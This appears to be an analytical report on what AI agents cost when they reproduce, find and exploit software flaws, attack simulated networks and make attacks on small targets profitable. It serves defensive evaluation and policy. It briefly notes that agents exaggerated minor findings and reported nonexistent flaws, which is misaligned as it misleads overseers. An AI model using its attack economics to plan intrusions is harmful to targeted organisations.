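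The case for list prices is mostly practical. They are public, so readers can check the total, and other teams can reproduce it or restate it later. Using them also means that attackers and defenders are priced by the same rule. If each research team guessed at black-market prices instead, two papers with identical token logs could report very different costs, and readers would have trouble telling whether the difference came from the agents or the guesses.

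The objection to using list prices is that they may not show whether an attacker can afford an attack. Attackers with a stolen account or a server they keep busy may pay a small fraction of the list price. But the evidence on what attackers pay is too thin to support a single figure. Attackers also differ, and some probably pay the list price or more, for example when a provider closes their accounts before they have used what they paid for.

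On balance, list prices are the better basis for the main result, with results for a range of lower prices shown next to it. The choice of price often matters little. In the earlier example where an attacker could lose accounts or servers when attempts failed, each success cost about $6,000, including $224 for tokens. Cutting the token price by 90% would lower the total to about $5,800.

In a contest with fixed dollar budgets, the price of model use can determine who wins. The attacker in the hypothetical contest needed 6 million tokens, but at $1 per million, its realistic budget of $4 bought only 4 million. A discount of more than a third would have let it finish. Testers can calculate that threshold without knowing what attackers actually pay, and readers can then judge whether real attackers are likely to get such a discount.

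## What it has cost agents to find and exploit single flaws

Published costs for an agent's work on a single flaw range from five cents to about $100,000. Most of the spread comes from differences in the task, which may be to reproduce a flaw that is already public, exploit a flaw that someone has described to the agent, find an unknown flaw, or both find and exploit one.

A model can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate capabilities, and an attacker needs both. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, give an example from tests at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, but when they asked it to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into exploits, it succeeded only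 twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the test. (The target was one component of Firefox, without the browser's other defences.)

### Reproducing public flaws

One of the lowest figures comes from *The $3 Exploit* (2026) by Quantro Security, which sells AI security products. The company reported that its agents tried to exploit 3,029 publicly disclosed flaws and produced a verified exploit for 2,183 (72%). The median exploit took 11 minutes and 308,000 tokens, and cost $2.83.

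According to Callahan (2026), in an article also called *The $3 Exploit*, Quantro's software ran each exploit against a vulnerable copy of the program and looked for a sign of success that it had specified beforehand. To count as a success, the same exploit also had to fail against the patched program, and harmless input had to produce no such sign. A second company, Loginsoft, checked the method and 998 of the results, but it also supplied data for the study, so the check was only partly independent.

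The sample skews the price low because it consists largely of open-source programs that run in a container, an isolated copy that software can set up automatically. Commercial products and network equipment can be much harder to obtain and run. The $2.83 also covers only computing, not the cost of building Quantro's system or of using an exploit against anyone.

The figure is also a median for successes, so it leaves out the attempts on the 846 flaws that Quantro's agents failed to exploit. If every attempt cost $2.83, the cost per success would be $3.93. If each failure cost ten times as much as a success, it would be $13.80. A few very expensive successes would also barely change the median, but a buyer of 2,000 exploits would have to pay for them. That buyer would need to know Quantro's total bill divided by its 2,183 successes, and the announcement gives neither the total nor the name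 of the model.

A company that sells defences against AI attacks benefits when those attacks look cheap. But a cost of a few dollars is plausible for public flaws in software that is easy to set up, given that Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent exploited flaws for $8.80 each two years earlier.

### Exploiting a flaw that someone has described

Triggering a flaw is often easier than using it to take control of a program with modern protections. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, January 2026) reports an experiment on the second task. Heelan gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code, and asked them to exploit it in six scenarios with different protections and goals. An automated check tested whether each exploit did what the scenario required. The agents produced more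 than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

Heelan allowed ten runs per agent and 30 million tokens per run, which came to about $30 for a full run with Opus 4.5. That token limit was enough for every task except the hardest, which GPT-5.2 solved in just over three hours with 50 million tokens, at a cost of about $50. Heelan puts the true cost closer to $150 because he had four agents working on the task in parallel.

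Neither sum includes Heelan's own time or the work of finding the flaw, which another of his agents had already done. He warns that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox, so the results don't show what an exploit for a major browser would cost.

In April 2026 Mohan Pedhapati, technical chief of the security firm Hacktron, used Claude Opus to turn a known flaw into an exploit for the old version of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* puts the cost at $2,283 for 2.3 billion tokens, plus about 20 hours of Pedhapati's time to get the model out of dead ends. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* gives a total of about $6,283. If the difference is Pedhapati's time, that time was valued at $200 an hour and cost nearly twice as much as the model.

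Three months later, Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reported a similar test on a recent version of Chrome. The models could study fixes that Chrome's developers had already published. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its Ultra setting, completed an exploit in three days for $1,596.89 with little help. The same model at its Medium setting got stuck, as did Grok 4.5, and Pedhapati stopped both after each had used more than 400 million tokens. The $1,596.89 excludes these failed runs. At the successful run's average price per token, the Medium run would have added about $330.

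The Chrome exploits therefore cost roughly ten to fifteen times as much as Heelan's hardest one, not counting staff time. That fits his warning about the size of the target, but each Chrome figure comes from a single success, and the models and flaws also differed.

Carlini and colleagues report similar costs for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025, and the model picked 40 that looked exploitable. It then tried to write exploits that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and more than half succeeded. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000. Another, which combined two flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

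Carlini and colleagues chose those two exploits to show what the model could do, so they may not be typical. The bills exclude the failed attempts on other flaws and the several days the researchers spent checking and writing up the results. More than half the attempts succeeded, so the model cost per success was less than twice the average cost of an attempt, but the researchers didn't publish that average. The two exploits also depend on a permission that most well-protected machines don't give to ordinary users.

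### Searching for unknown flaws

Searching for flaws costs more because most runs find nothing important. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Each run focused on a different file, and they began with the files the model rated most likely to contain flaws. About a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious finding was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash machines over a network, and the runs produced several dozen other findings.

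The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. A buyer who wanted a flaw that serious would have had to pay for the whole search. For a buyer who could use any of the findings, the search cost at most $330 to $560 per finding, assuming "several dozen" means between 36 and 60.

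Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. The one that Carlini and colleagues describe in most detail had gone unnoticed for 16 years. They thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit, so an attacker might have gained nothing from finding it.

Both searches were mainly for errors in how programs use memory. Software can detect such errors reliably, and Carlini and colleagues hadn't yet seen a false alarm in FFmpeg. Other flaws arise because a program does something its designers didn't intend, such as letting the wrong person log in. No tool can confirm those as reliably, so checking them costs more.

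The dollar figures also exclude what Anthropic paid professional contractors to check reports before sending them to the software's developers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, which makes its findings more credible, but Anthropic still had to pay for the reviews. An attacker could skip most of this work and just try the findings. But few attackers could have bought those runs at any price, because Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

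*Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, gives prices for models that anyone can use. One search of a moderately sized program takes about 10 million tokens, which cost $150 with Claude Opus and $30 with Claude Sonnet. Five searches with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, averaged 27 million tokens each, but its lower price per token kept the cost close to Sonnet's. These prices are per search, whether or not it finds anything. If one search in ten found a new flaw, Sonnet would cost $300 per flaw.

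APNIC's Opus search cost $15 per million tokens, whereas Heelan paid about $1 per million with Opus 4.5. Caching may explain much of this gap. The agents in APNIC's workflow repeatedly start with an empty record and reload what they need from files, so less of their text probably qualifies for the cached rate. The two may also have used versions of Opus with different prices. Multiplying one study's token count by another's average price could therefore give a total that is off by a factor of about 15.

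### Weaknesses in cryptography

The most expensive searches in this section were for weaknesses in mathematical methods rather than mistakes in programs. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, at an estimated cost of $100,000. Several agents worked at once, which made it possible to spend nearly $1,700 an hour. One researcher, who wasn't an expert in that branch of cryptography, supervised them over a week.

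Success here meant finding a faster attack on HAWK. At one small key size, the attack cut the expected work needed to recover a secret key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) reports that the attack code ran in a few hours against a weakened version that HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge.

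Anthropic spent about another $100,000 on an improved attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack applies only to a simplified version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, and is far too slow to use even there. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning the necessary cryptography, checking the result and preparing the paper. At $200 an hour, 300 hours would add $60,000 to the model bill. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because the researchers could run it and see whether it worked.

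Neither sum is strictly a cost per success, because Anthropic also searched for weaknesses in other ciphers, sometimes with only small improvements, and gives no costs for that work. An organisation looking for one comparable weakness might have to pay for several disappointing projects first.

### Finding and exploiting planted flaws

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* measured the cost of both finding and exploiting a flaw. The testers built ten vulnerable websites, each modelled on a real security failure, and hid a flag in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all solved the same nine. The cost per success was under $1 on six sites and between $1 and $10 on the other three. On those three, the models found the flag in 30% to 60% of runs at around $2 a run, or about $3 to $7 per success.

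The agents did worse when the testers gave them the domain that hosted all the challenges instead of one site at a time. They missed some flags, and the cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, though it stayed below $10. Even this was easier than a real search, because the domain contained ten flaws and the agents could tell from the flags when they had succeeded. Wiz Research and Irregular found that without such a clear sign, agents exaggerated minor findings and reported flaws that weren't there.

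These costs exclude developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying someone to supervise it. A real incident that the two firms investigated suggests how much the setting matters. An agent worked for about an hour and made some 500 tool calls without finding how an intruder had got in. A human investigator started again with a wider search and found the answer in about five minutes.

According to Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026), the agents did for under $50 what would typically cost close to $100,000 with human researchers. The $100,000 may well be the sum of the bounties for the flaws, since Wiz Research and Irregular list bounties for eight of the ten, totaling $92,300. That total includes $12,000 for the challenge that no agent solved. A bounty reflects how much a company values learning about a flaw, and can be far more than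 the wages of the person who found it.

Costs can be lower still when the targets are small. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) covers packages of code for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. It reports an average model cost of 8.9 cents per package, and 8.4 cents for the packages that the system exploited. The total bill works out to 5 cents per valid exploit, because one package can yield several. For an attacker who needs only one way into each package, the more relevant figure is the total bill divided by the number of packages exploited.

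### Smart contracts and the profit from an exploit

Researchers can compare an exploit's cost with its revenue when the target is a smart contract, because the exploit takes money directly. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had 60 minutes to attack a simulated copy of a contract, and succeeded if it increased its holdings by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

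That total is a poor guide to profit, because the researchers had chosen contracts they knew were vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a second test on contracts with no known flaws. They started with 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025. They kept the 2,849 that used a common token standard, had traded recently, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading.

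On 3 October 2025 the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against simulated copies of all 2,849. Both agents found two new flaws, and their exploits were worth $3,694 in total. They calculated costs for GPT-5, the cheaper of the two agents.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | $3,476 ÷ 2,849 | $1.22 |
| Share of runs that succeeded | 2 ÷ 2,849 | 0.07%, or about one in 1,400 |
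| Cost per flaw found and exploited | $3,476 ÷ 2 | $1,738 |
| Revenue per exploit | $3,694 ÷ 2 | $1,847 |
| Profit per exploit | $1,847 − $1,738 | $109 |
| Profit on the whole scan | $3,694 − $3,476 | $218 |

The agent was cheap to run, but it needed about 1,400 runs for each success. As in Fang and colleagues' test on real websites, the success rate depends on both how many targets have a flaw and how often the agent succeeds on those that do.

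The $218 profit would pay for less than four and a half hours of staff time on the whole scan at $50 an hour, and little more than one hour at $200. Building the agent and the simulator must have taken far longer, although an attacker could spread that cost over many scans.

The average also depends heavily on just two finds, and a 95% confidence interval for the cost per success runs from about $480 to $14,400. One exploit was worth about $2,500 and the other roughly $1,200, so the scan would have lost money if it had missed either one. But the larger exploit could have taken nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was at stake, and the same $3,476 scan would then have made a profit of about $17,000. Two contracts also accounted for 92% of the money in the part of SCONE-bench that tested models on exploits from after their training data ended. An attacker who ran many scans might therefore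 earn most of the profit from a few large thefts, which a sample of two is unlikely to include.

A count of successes also leaves out how much money each exploit takes. On one contract in the benchmark, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were each credited with one success, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Opus 4.5 took more because it went on to attack other places with the same flaw.

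Xiao and colleagues describe their costs as a rough upper bound, since an attacker could screen out more of the sound contracts before paying for runs. This is reasonable for the cost of using the models. The break-even value was $1,738, so scanning contracts where an exploit could take less than that would lose money on average. A threshold above $1,000 might have improved the return, but it could have excluded the smaller find.

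An attacker's total cost could be higher than $3,476, though, because that figure leaves out staff and the cost of turning stolen currency into cash without getting caught. The simulated agent also started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, whereas a real attacker would have to own or borrow whatever the exploit needed. Someone else may also exploit the flaw first. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, a real attacker exploited it and took about $1,000.

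Xiao and colleagues expect the cost of finding flaws to fall sharply, partly because newer models need fewer tokens. Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2%. They calculate that an attacker could get about 3.4 times (1 ÷ 0.298) as many successful exploits for the same computing budget as six months earlier. The fall is given as 65.8% in the caption to their chart, which would mean 2.9 times as many. The researchers estimated the token counts behind both percentages by dividing the number of characters by four.

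The 3.4-fold gain assumes that failed runs get cheaper as quickly as successful ones, but the saving was measured only on successful exploits of contracts with known flaws. In the scan of 2,849 contracts, nearly all the money was spent on runs that found nothing. If the two successful runs cost the average of $1.22 each, making them 70% cheaper would have saved less than $2 of the $3,476 total. An attacker would save far more by screening contracts better or giving up sooner on unpromising ones.

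### Why these figures have no useful average

The table sorts the main measurements by the agent's task. None of them includes the cost of building the agent or the staff time listed in the last column.

| Stage | Target and model | Model cost | What the figure covers | Also left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw | Quantro Security: 3,029 public flaws | $2.83 | Median successful exploit | Failed attempts |
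| Exploiting a described flaw | Heelan: QuickJS, GPT-5.2 | About $150 | Hardest task, with four agents in parallel | Finding the flaw, staff time |
| Exploiting a described flaw | Carlini and colleagues: Linux, Mythos Preview | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 | Two selected successes | Failures on other flaws, days of checking |
| Exploiting a described flaw | Hacktron: older Chrome, Claude Opus | $2,283 | One success | About 20 hours of human help |
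| Exploiting a described flaw | Pedhapati: recent Chrome, GPT-5.6 Sol | $1,597 | One success | Two failed runs, staff time |
| Finding a new flaw | APNIC: moderately sized program, Sonnet or Opus | $30 or $150 | One search, successful or not | Repeat searches, checking |
| Finding a new flaw | Carlini and colleagues: FFmpeg, Mythos Preview | About $10,000 | Several hundred runs, several important flaws | Human review |
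| Finding a new flaw | Carlini and colleagues: OpenBSD, Mythos Preview | Under $20,000 | About 1,000 runs, several dozen findings | Human review |
| Finding a new flaw | Anthropic: HAWK, Mythos Preview | About $100,000 | One successful project | The researcher's time, other projects |
| Finding and exploiting a planted flaw | Wiz Research and Irregular: nine websites, three models | Under $10 | Cost per success | Supervision, the unsolved tenth site |
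| Finding and exploiting a new flaw | Xiao and colleagues: 2,849 smart contracts, GPT-5 | $1,738 | Cost per success across the whole scan | Staff time, cashing out |

Averaging across the stages would give a price that applies to none of them. The mean of Quantro's $2.83 and the smart-contract figure of $1,738 is about $870, 300 times the cost of the first job and half the cost of the second. The figures also measure different things, since some are medians or the cost of a single success and others are the total cost of a search.

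Even within one experiment, the cost per success depends greatly on how far the attack has to get. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash it caused. The model caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories and took full control of ten programs. Both results came from the same total spending, so the average cost per takeover was about 60 times the cost per mild crash. Opus 4.6 also caused crashes but never took full control, so its test gives no cost per takeover.

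An attacker who starts with nothing has to pay for both finding and exploiting, so those costs add up. Suppose finding a flaw costs F, trying to exploit it costs E, and a share x of the flaws turn out to be exploitable. The cost of a working exploit is then

> (F + E) / x

If finding a flaw costs $500 (F) and trying to exploit it costs $1,500 (E), a working exploit costs $2,000 when every flaw is exploitable and $20,000 when one in ten is. The average of F and E, $1,000, is too low in both cases.

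The value of x depends on the target's defences as well as the model. In the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found many flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't exploited any of them from outside. The same search did produce usable exploits for attackers who already had an account on the machine.

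## What real attackers spend on an intrusion

A working exploit gets an attacker past one weakness, but most attackers want something beyond it, such as a company's files or a ransom. Getting it takes a whole operation, which can include servers, hired help and a way to launder money. Researchers have estimated the cost of using AI agents far better for the middle of such operations than for the beginning or end.

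### The stages of an operation

Five stages are enough to work out what an intrusion costs: reconnaissance (learning about the target), entry, movement from the first machine to more valuable ones, theft or damage, and cashing out.

| Stage | What researchers have priced agents on | What an attacker may still have to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Exploring a simulated network from inside | Choosing victims worth attacking |
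| Entry | Finding and exploiting single flaws | Stolen passwords, bought access, rented servers |
| Movement | Simulated networks and one real cloud system | Staying ahead of a security team |
| Theft or damage | The last steps on simulated networks, sorting stolen email | Storage, ransomware |
| Cashing out | Simulated thefts from smart contracts | Negotiating, laundering, the risk of arrest |

An expert can take weeks or months to complete an operation, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. The tests below cover hours or days of that work.

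### The 32-step corporate network

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two: a corporate network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to complete, and an industrial control system, which takes seven. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens per run.

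With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model, completed 9.8. The best run at any budget reached step 22, which is 69% of the steps but only about 6 of the 14 expert hours (43%), because the later steps take longer.

That best run, by Opus 4.6, cost about $80 and took around ten hours, according to figures from AISI's paper cited in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, a blog post by the software consultant Bowley. In July 2026 AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85.

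Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised Opus 4.6's average from 9.8 steps to 15.6. If cost was proportional to tokens, the first 10 million cost about $8.50, or 87 cents a step. The other 90 million cost about $76 and added 5.8 steps, at about $13 each. None of these runs finished the attack. Ten failures at $85 each suggest that a complete attack with Opus 4.6 would cost more than about $330 (with 95% confidence).

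Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that it did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. By then AISI had raised its estimate of the time a human expert would need to 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model completed the corporate range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in three of ten attempts.

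Bowley argues that a human was still cheaper. He estimates that a Mythos Preview run cost about $880, which at three successes in ten comes to roughly $2,900 per complete attack. He sets this against a professional tester working for 14 hours at $125 to $190 an hour, or about $1,750 to $2,625. (He describes these as UK rates but gives no source for them.)

The estimate of $880 is probably too high. Bowley multiplies the Opus 4.6 cost of $85 by five, because Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, and then roughly doubles it, assuming the harder steps took more tokens. But AISI capped both models at 100 million tokens, so $425, without the doubling, is a better guess. A complete attack would then have cost about $1,400 with the first version and $700 with the second. If the job takes a human 20 hours, the human's cost rises to between $2,500 and $3,800. On those figures the model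 was already cheaper than the human, but they rely on an estimate of the human's time and assume the human always succeeds.

The range was an easy target because the models started inside the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

### A hardened network for $168

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network had separate areas for corporate, management and research systems, and its machines had automated protection. AISI hadn't planted a route through it, so the models had to find their own. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it.

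GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated fault cut short its only other run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

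When every run succeeds, the cost per success is the average cost of a run. AISI reports medians, which may differ from the average because costs varied considerably between runs, with the fastest costing only about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would raise the cost per success by about 28%.

Cheaper tokens explain only part of the fall from $429 to $168. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model costs $8 per million input tokens, 40 cents per million cached ones and $40 per million output tokens. New input and output cost 20% less than with GPT-6 Astra, and cached input costs 60% less. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, and at these prices that many tokens can only cost $168 if most of them were cached. The same tokens would have cost about $240 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. So the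 price cut accounts for a little over a quarter of the fall, and the rest must come from the newer model getting there with less work. (This assumes that AISI's costs are list prices.)

The $168 still doesn't buy a real intrusion. AISI had removed the models' safeguards. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and no security team, human or AI, was watching. The network had no cloud services and no real users, which is unusual for a company today. The models had no passwords, but a configuration error let them skip much of the entry stage by reaching internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

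AISI similarly told Mathur's readers that an attacker would still have to get in, and then avoid or act faster than anyone trying to stop them. It plans to test the next version starting both outside and inside the network, which would let it estimate the cost of entry separately.

### AISI's own cloud system

Tests on simulated networks don't show whether agents do as well on a system that people use. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week exercise against a separate copy of the institute's own research platform, with the same defences but no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that such a researcher shouldn't see.

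One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers hadn't known about it and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project, which used several models and methods, cost less than £1,000 in tokens.

Staff time almost certainly cost more. One engineer working for the full two weeks at $125 an hour would cost $10,000, and AISI used people from three teams. Asking a model to read the source code looked cheapest but took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to sort real problems from exaggerated ones. An attacker who skipped the sorting and tried each idea would risk detection. AISI's basic alerting system flagged nothing, but its more advanced one flagged some of the agents' more aggressive behaviour.

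As with the ranges, the £150 doesn't cover the work an outsider would have to do to reach the starting position. Sometimes another intruder has already done that work. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the US research organisation RAND, reports that one model saved time and money by using progress a different model had made on the same system.

### Why longer operations may cost disproportionately more

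AISI's evidence suggests that an operation ten times as long as those in these results would cost more than ten times as much. According to The Decoder, AISI compared human working time with agents' token use on 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research institute. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week.

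GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens. If an hour's task takes a million tokens, the agent would cost $2.30, compared with $125 for a professional at the bottom of Bowley's range. If a week's task takes a billion tokens, the agent would cost $2,300, compared with $5,000 for 40 hours of the same person's time. The agent's cost advantage shrinks from a factor of 54 to about two. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and a newer model may need far fewer tokens, so the factor of two could easily be ten or less than one. But they are a good reason not to multiply $168 by the number of weeks in an operation.

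### What attackers had to spend without agents

The best-known attempt to assign budgets to real attackers is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) on protecting AI models from theft. The report defines five levels of "operational capacity" (OC).

| Level | Kind of operation | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
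| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard work by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top priority for one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

These are definitions to help organisations plan their defences, not measurements of what such groups have spent. The dollar amounts also don't seem to cover everyone's time. Three weeks of a professional's work at $125 an hour would cost $15,000, which is more than the OC2 limit. Attackers at the higher levels also already have servers, tools and contacts that a new group would have to pay for.

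The table still gives a sense of scale. The usual cap of about $3 in capture-the-flag tests is about 0.3% of the amateur's $1,000 budget. That budget would pay for nearly six median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on a network that AISI built to resist much better attackers. If the amateur could get similar results outside the laboratory, budgets alone would no longer separate OC1 from the levels above it.

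Some individual stages of an intrusion have market prices. In April 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys undisclosed exploits and resells them to governments, publicly offered to pay $5 million to $7 million for an exploit that breaks into iPhones and up to $3 million for one that works on Chrome. Nobody outside the trade knows how many sales take place at those prices.

Exploit prices are also far above the cost of the labour. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 exploits for undisclosed flaws and found that the median exploit took 22 days to develop after someone had discovered the flaw. At eight hours a day and $190 an hour, that is about $33,000. Finding the flaw, failed projects and scarcity must account for much of the difference. A test that charged an attacking agent $3 million for a Chrome exploit would be using the price a buyer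 pays, whereas the model costs in the last section are closer to what it costs to make one.

Ordinary criminals seldom need expensive methods to break in, because they can buy access that someone else has already obtained. The security firm KELA collected more than 1,000 advertisements for access to company networks between July 2020 and June 2021. The median asking price was $1,000, but access to a few large companies was priced much higher, which raised the mean to $5,400. Attackers often pay for ransomware with a share of the ransom. According to a US indictment from May 2024, the man who ran LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware groups, took 20% of each ransom, and whoever carried out the attack kept the rest.

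The cost of laundering is harder to estimate, because criminals have little reason to publish what they pay and the cost depends on the sum, the currency and how hard the police are looking.

### Which stage gets cheaper

These prices are rough and date from different times, but they are enough for an example. Suppose an attacker buys access to a company for $1,000, hires an expert for 20 hours at $125 an hour to take over the network, and collects a ransom of $10,000, of which 20% goes to the ransomware supplier. The costs are $1,000, $2,500 and $2,000, or $5,500 in total. If an agent can replace the expert for $168, that stage becomes 93% cheaper and the total falls by 42%, to $3,168. Making the model free would cut that remaining total by only another 5%.

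*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that AI's main danger in cyberattacks is a sudden fall in the cost of stages that used to be too slow, too expensive or too difficult for most attackers. A defender can't tell from an AI's high score on a hacking puzzle whether those costs have fallen.

They begin with a "basket" of typical attacks, modelled on the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. They chose the attacks using incident databases and over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts had catalogued. For each attack, they look for the bottlenecks, the stages where attackers tend to get stuck. The cost of a stage includes the time, labour and expertise it takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They then design tests for those stages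 and compare the agent, or a person using it, with a person working without AI. Finally, they combine the savings into one score, which can give more weight to common or serious attacks.

In early 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues ran 50 such tests on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowing only 30 commands per attempt. The model solved 12, but none of the 12 hardest. Those results are now dated, but they also observed that researchers had concentrated on exploits and paid much less attention to avoiding detection and keeping access. Much of that gap remains in Zero Energy, which has no security team watching.

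The single score is the weakest part of the method. Hours, expertise and dollars can't be added together without an exchange rate, and the right rate differs between attackers. In the example above, a skilled attacker with free evenings might save no cash by using an agent. Someone who has no skills and can't find an expert to hire would go from being unable to attack at any price to being able to attack for about $3,000. Averaging the two wouldn't give an accurate picture of either attacker. The list of bottlenecks is more useful than the score because it shows which costs a test has to include for its total to be meaningful.

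### When a small target becomes worth attacking

Criminals don't attack everything they can afford to attack, because the attack also has to pay. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of the incentive:

> value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

The last term is a fixed cost, so an attacker needs enough victims to cover it. This explains why criminals have preferred popular software even though it is better protected. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper.

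Suppose an exploit reaches 5% of a program's users and each victim yields $50. If the program has 10 million users, the attacker takes in $25 million and profits whether the exploit costs $5,000 or $1 million to develop. If it has 10,000 users, the attacker takes in $25,000, which means losing $75,000 if development costs $100,000 but making $20,000 if it costs $5,000. Cheaper development therefore hardly matters for the large program, but it can make the small one worth attacking. The break-even number of victims is the development cost divided by the profit per victim, so cutting the cost from $100,000 to $5,000 lowers it from 2,000 to 100.

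An attacker pays the cost of taking over a network again for every victim, so the formula subtracts it from the profit per victim. Suppose a firm would pay a ransom of only $2,000. At the earlier prices, access costs $1,000 and the ransomware supplier takes $400. Hiring the expert for $2,500 would lose the attacker $1,900 on each such firm, so attacking more of them would only increase the loss. With the agent, the attacker makes $432 from each firm that pays, but the overall profit disappears if more than about a quarter of such firms refuse.

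Models can also increase what each victim is worth to an attacker. Most ransomware treats all victims alike, because reading each one's files by hand would cost too much. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could do the reading, using half a million emails from 150 employees of the failed energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords, of which just under 70% were genuine. The cheapest suitable models of early 2025 cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, of which more than 95% were genuine. The models cost 40 to 67 times as much as the tool, but still less than 70 cents per employee. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the extra cost would be worth paying if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

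Their paper assumed that models would give little help to the most skilled attackers, because in early 2025 human experts were still better at finding and exploiting flaws. The results on Zero Energy make that assumption look out of date. The argument about small targets doesn't depend on that assumption, and if anything it gets stronger as models improve.

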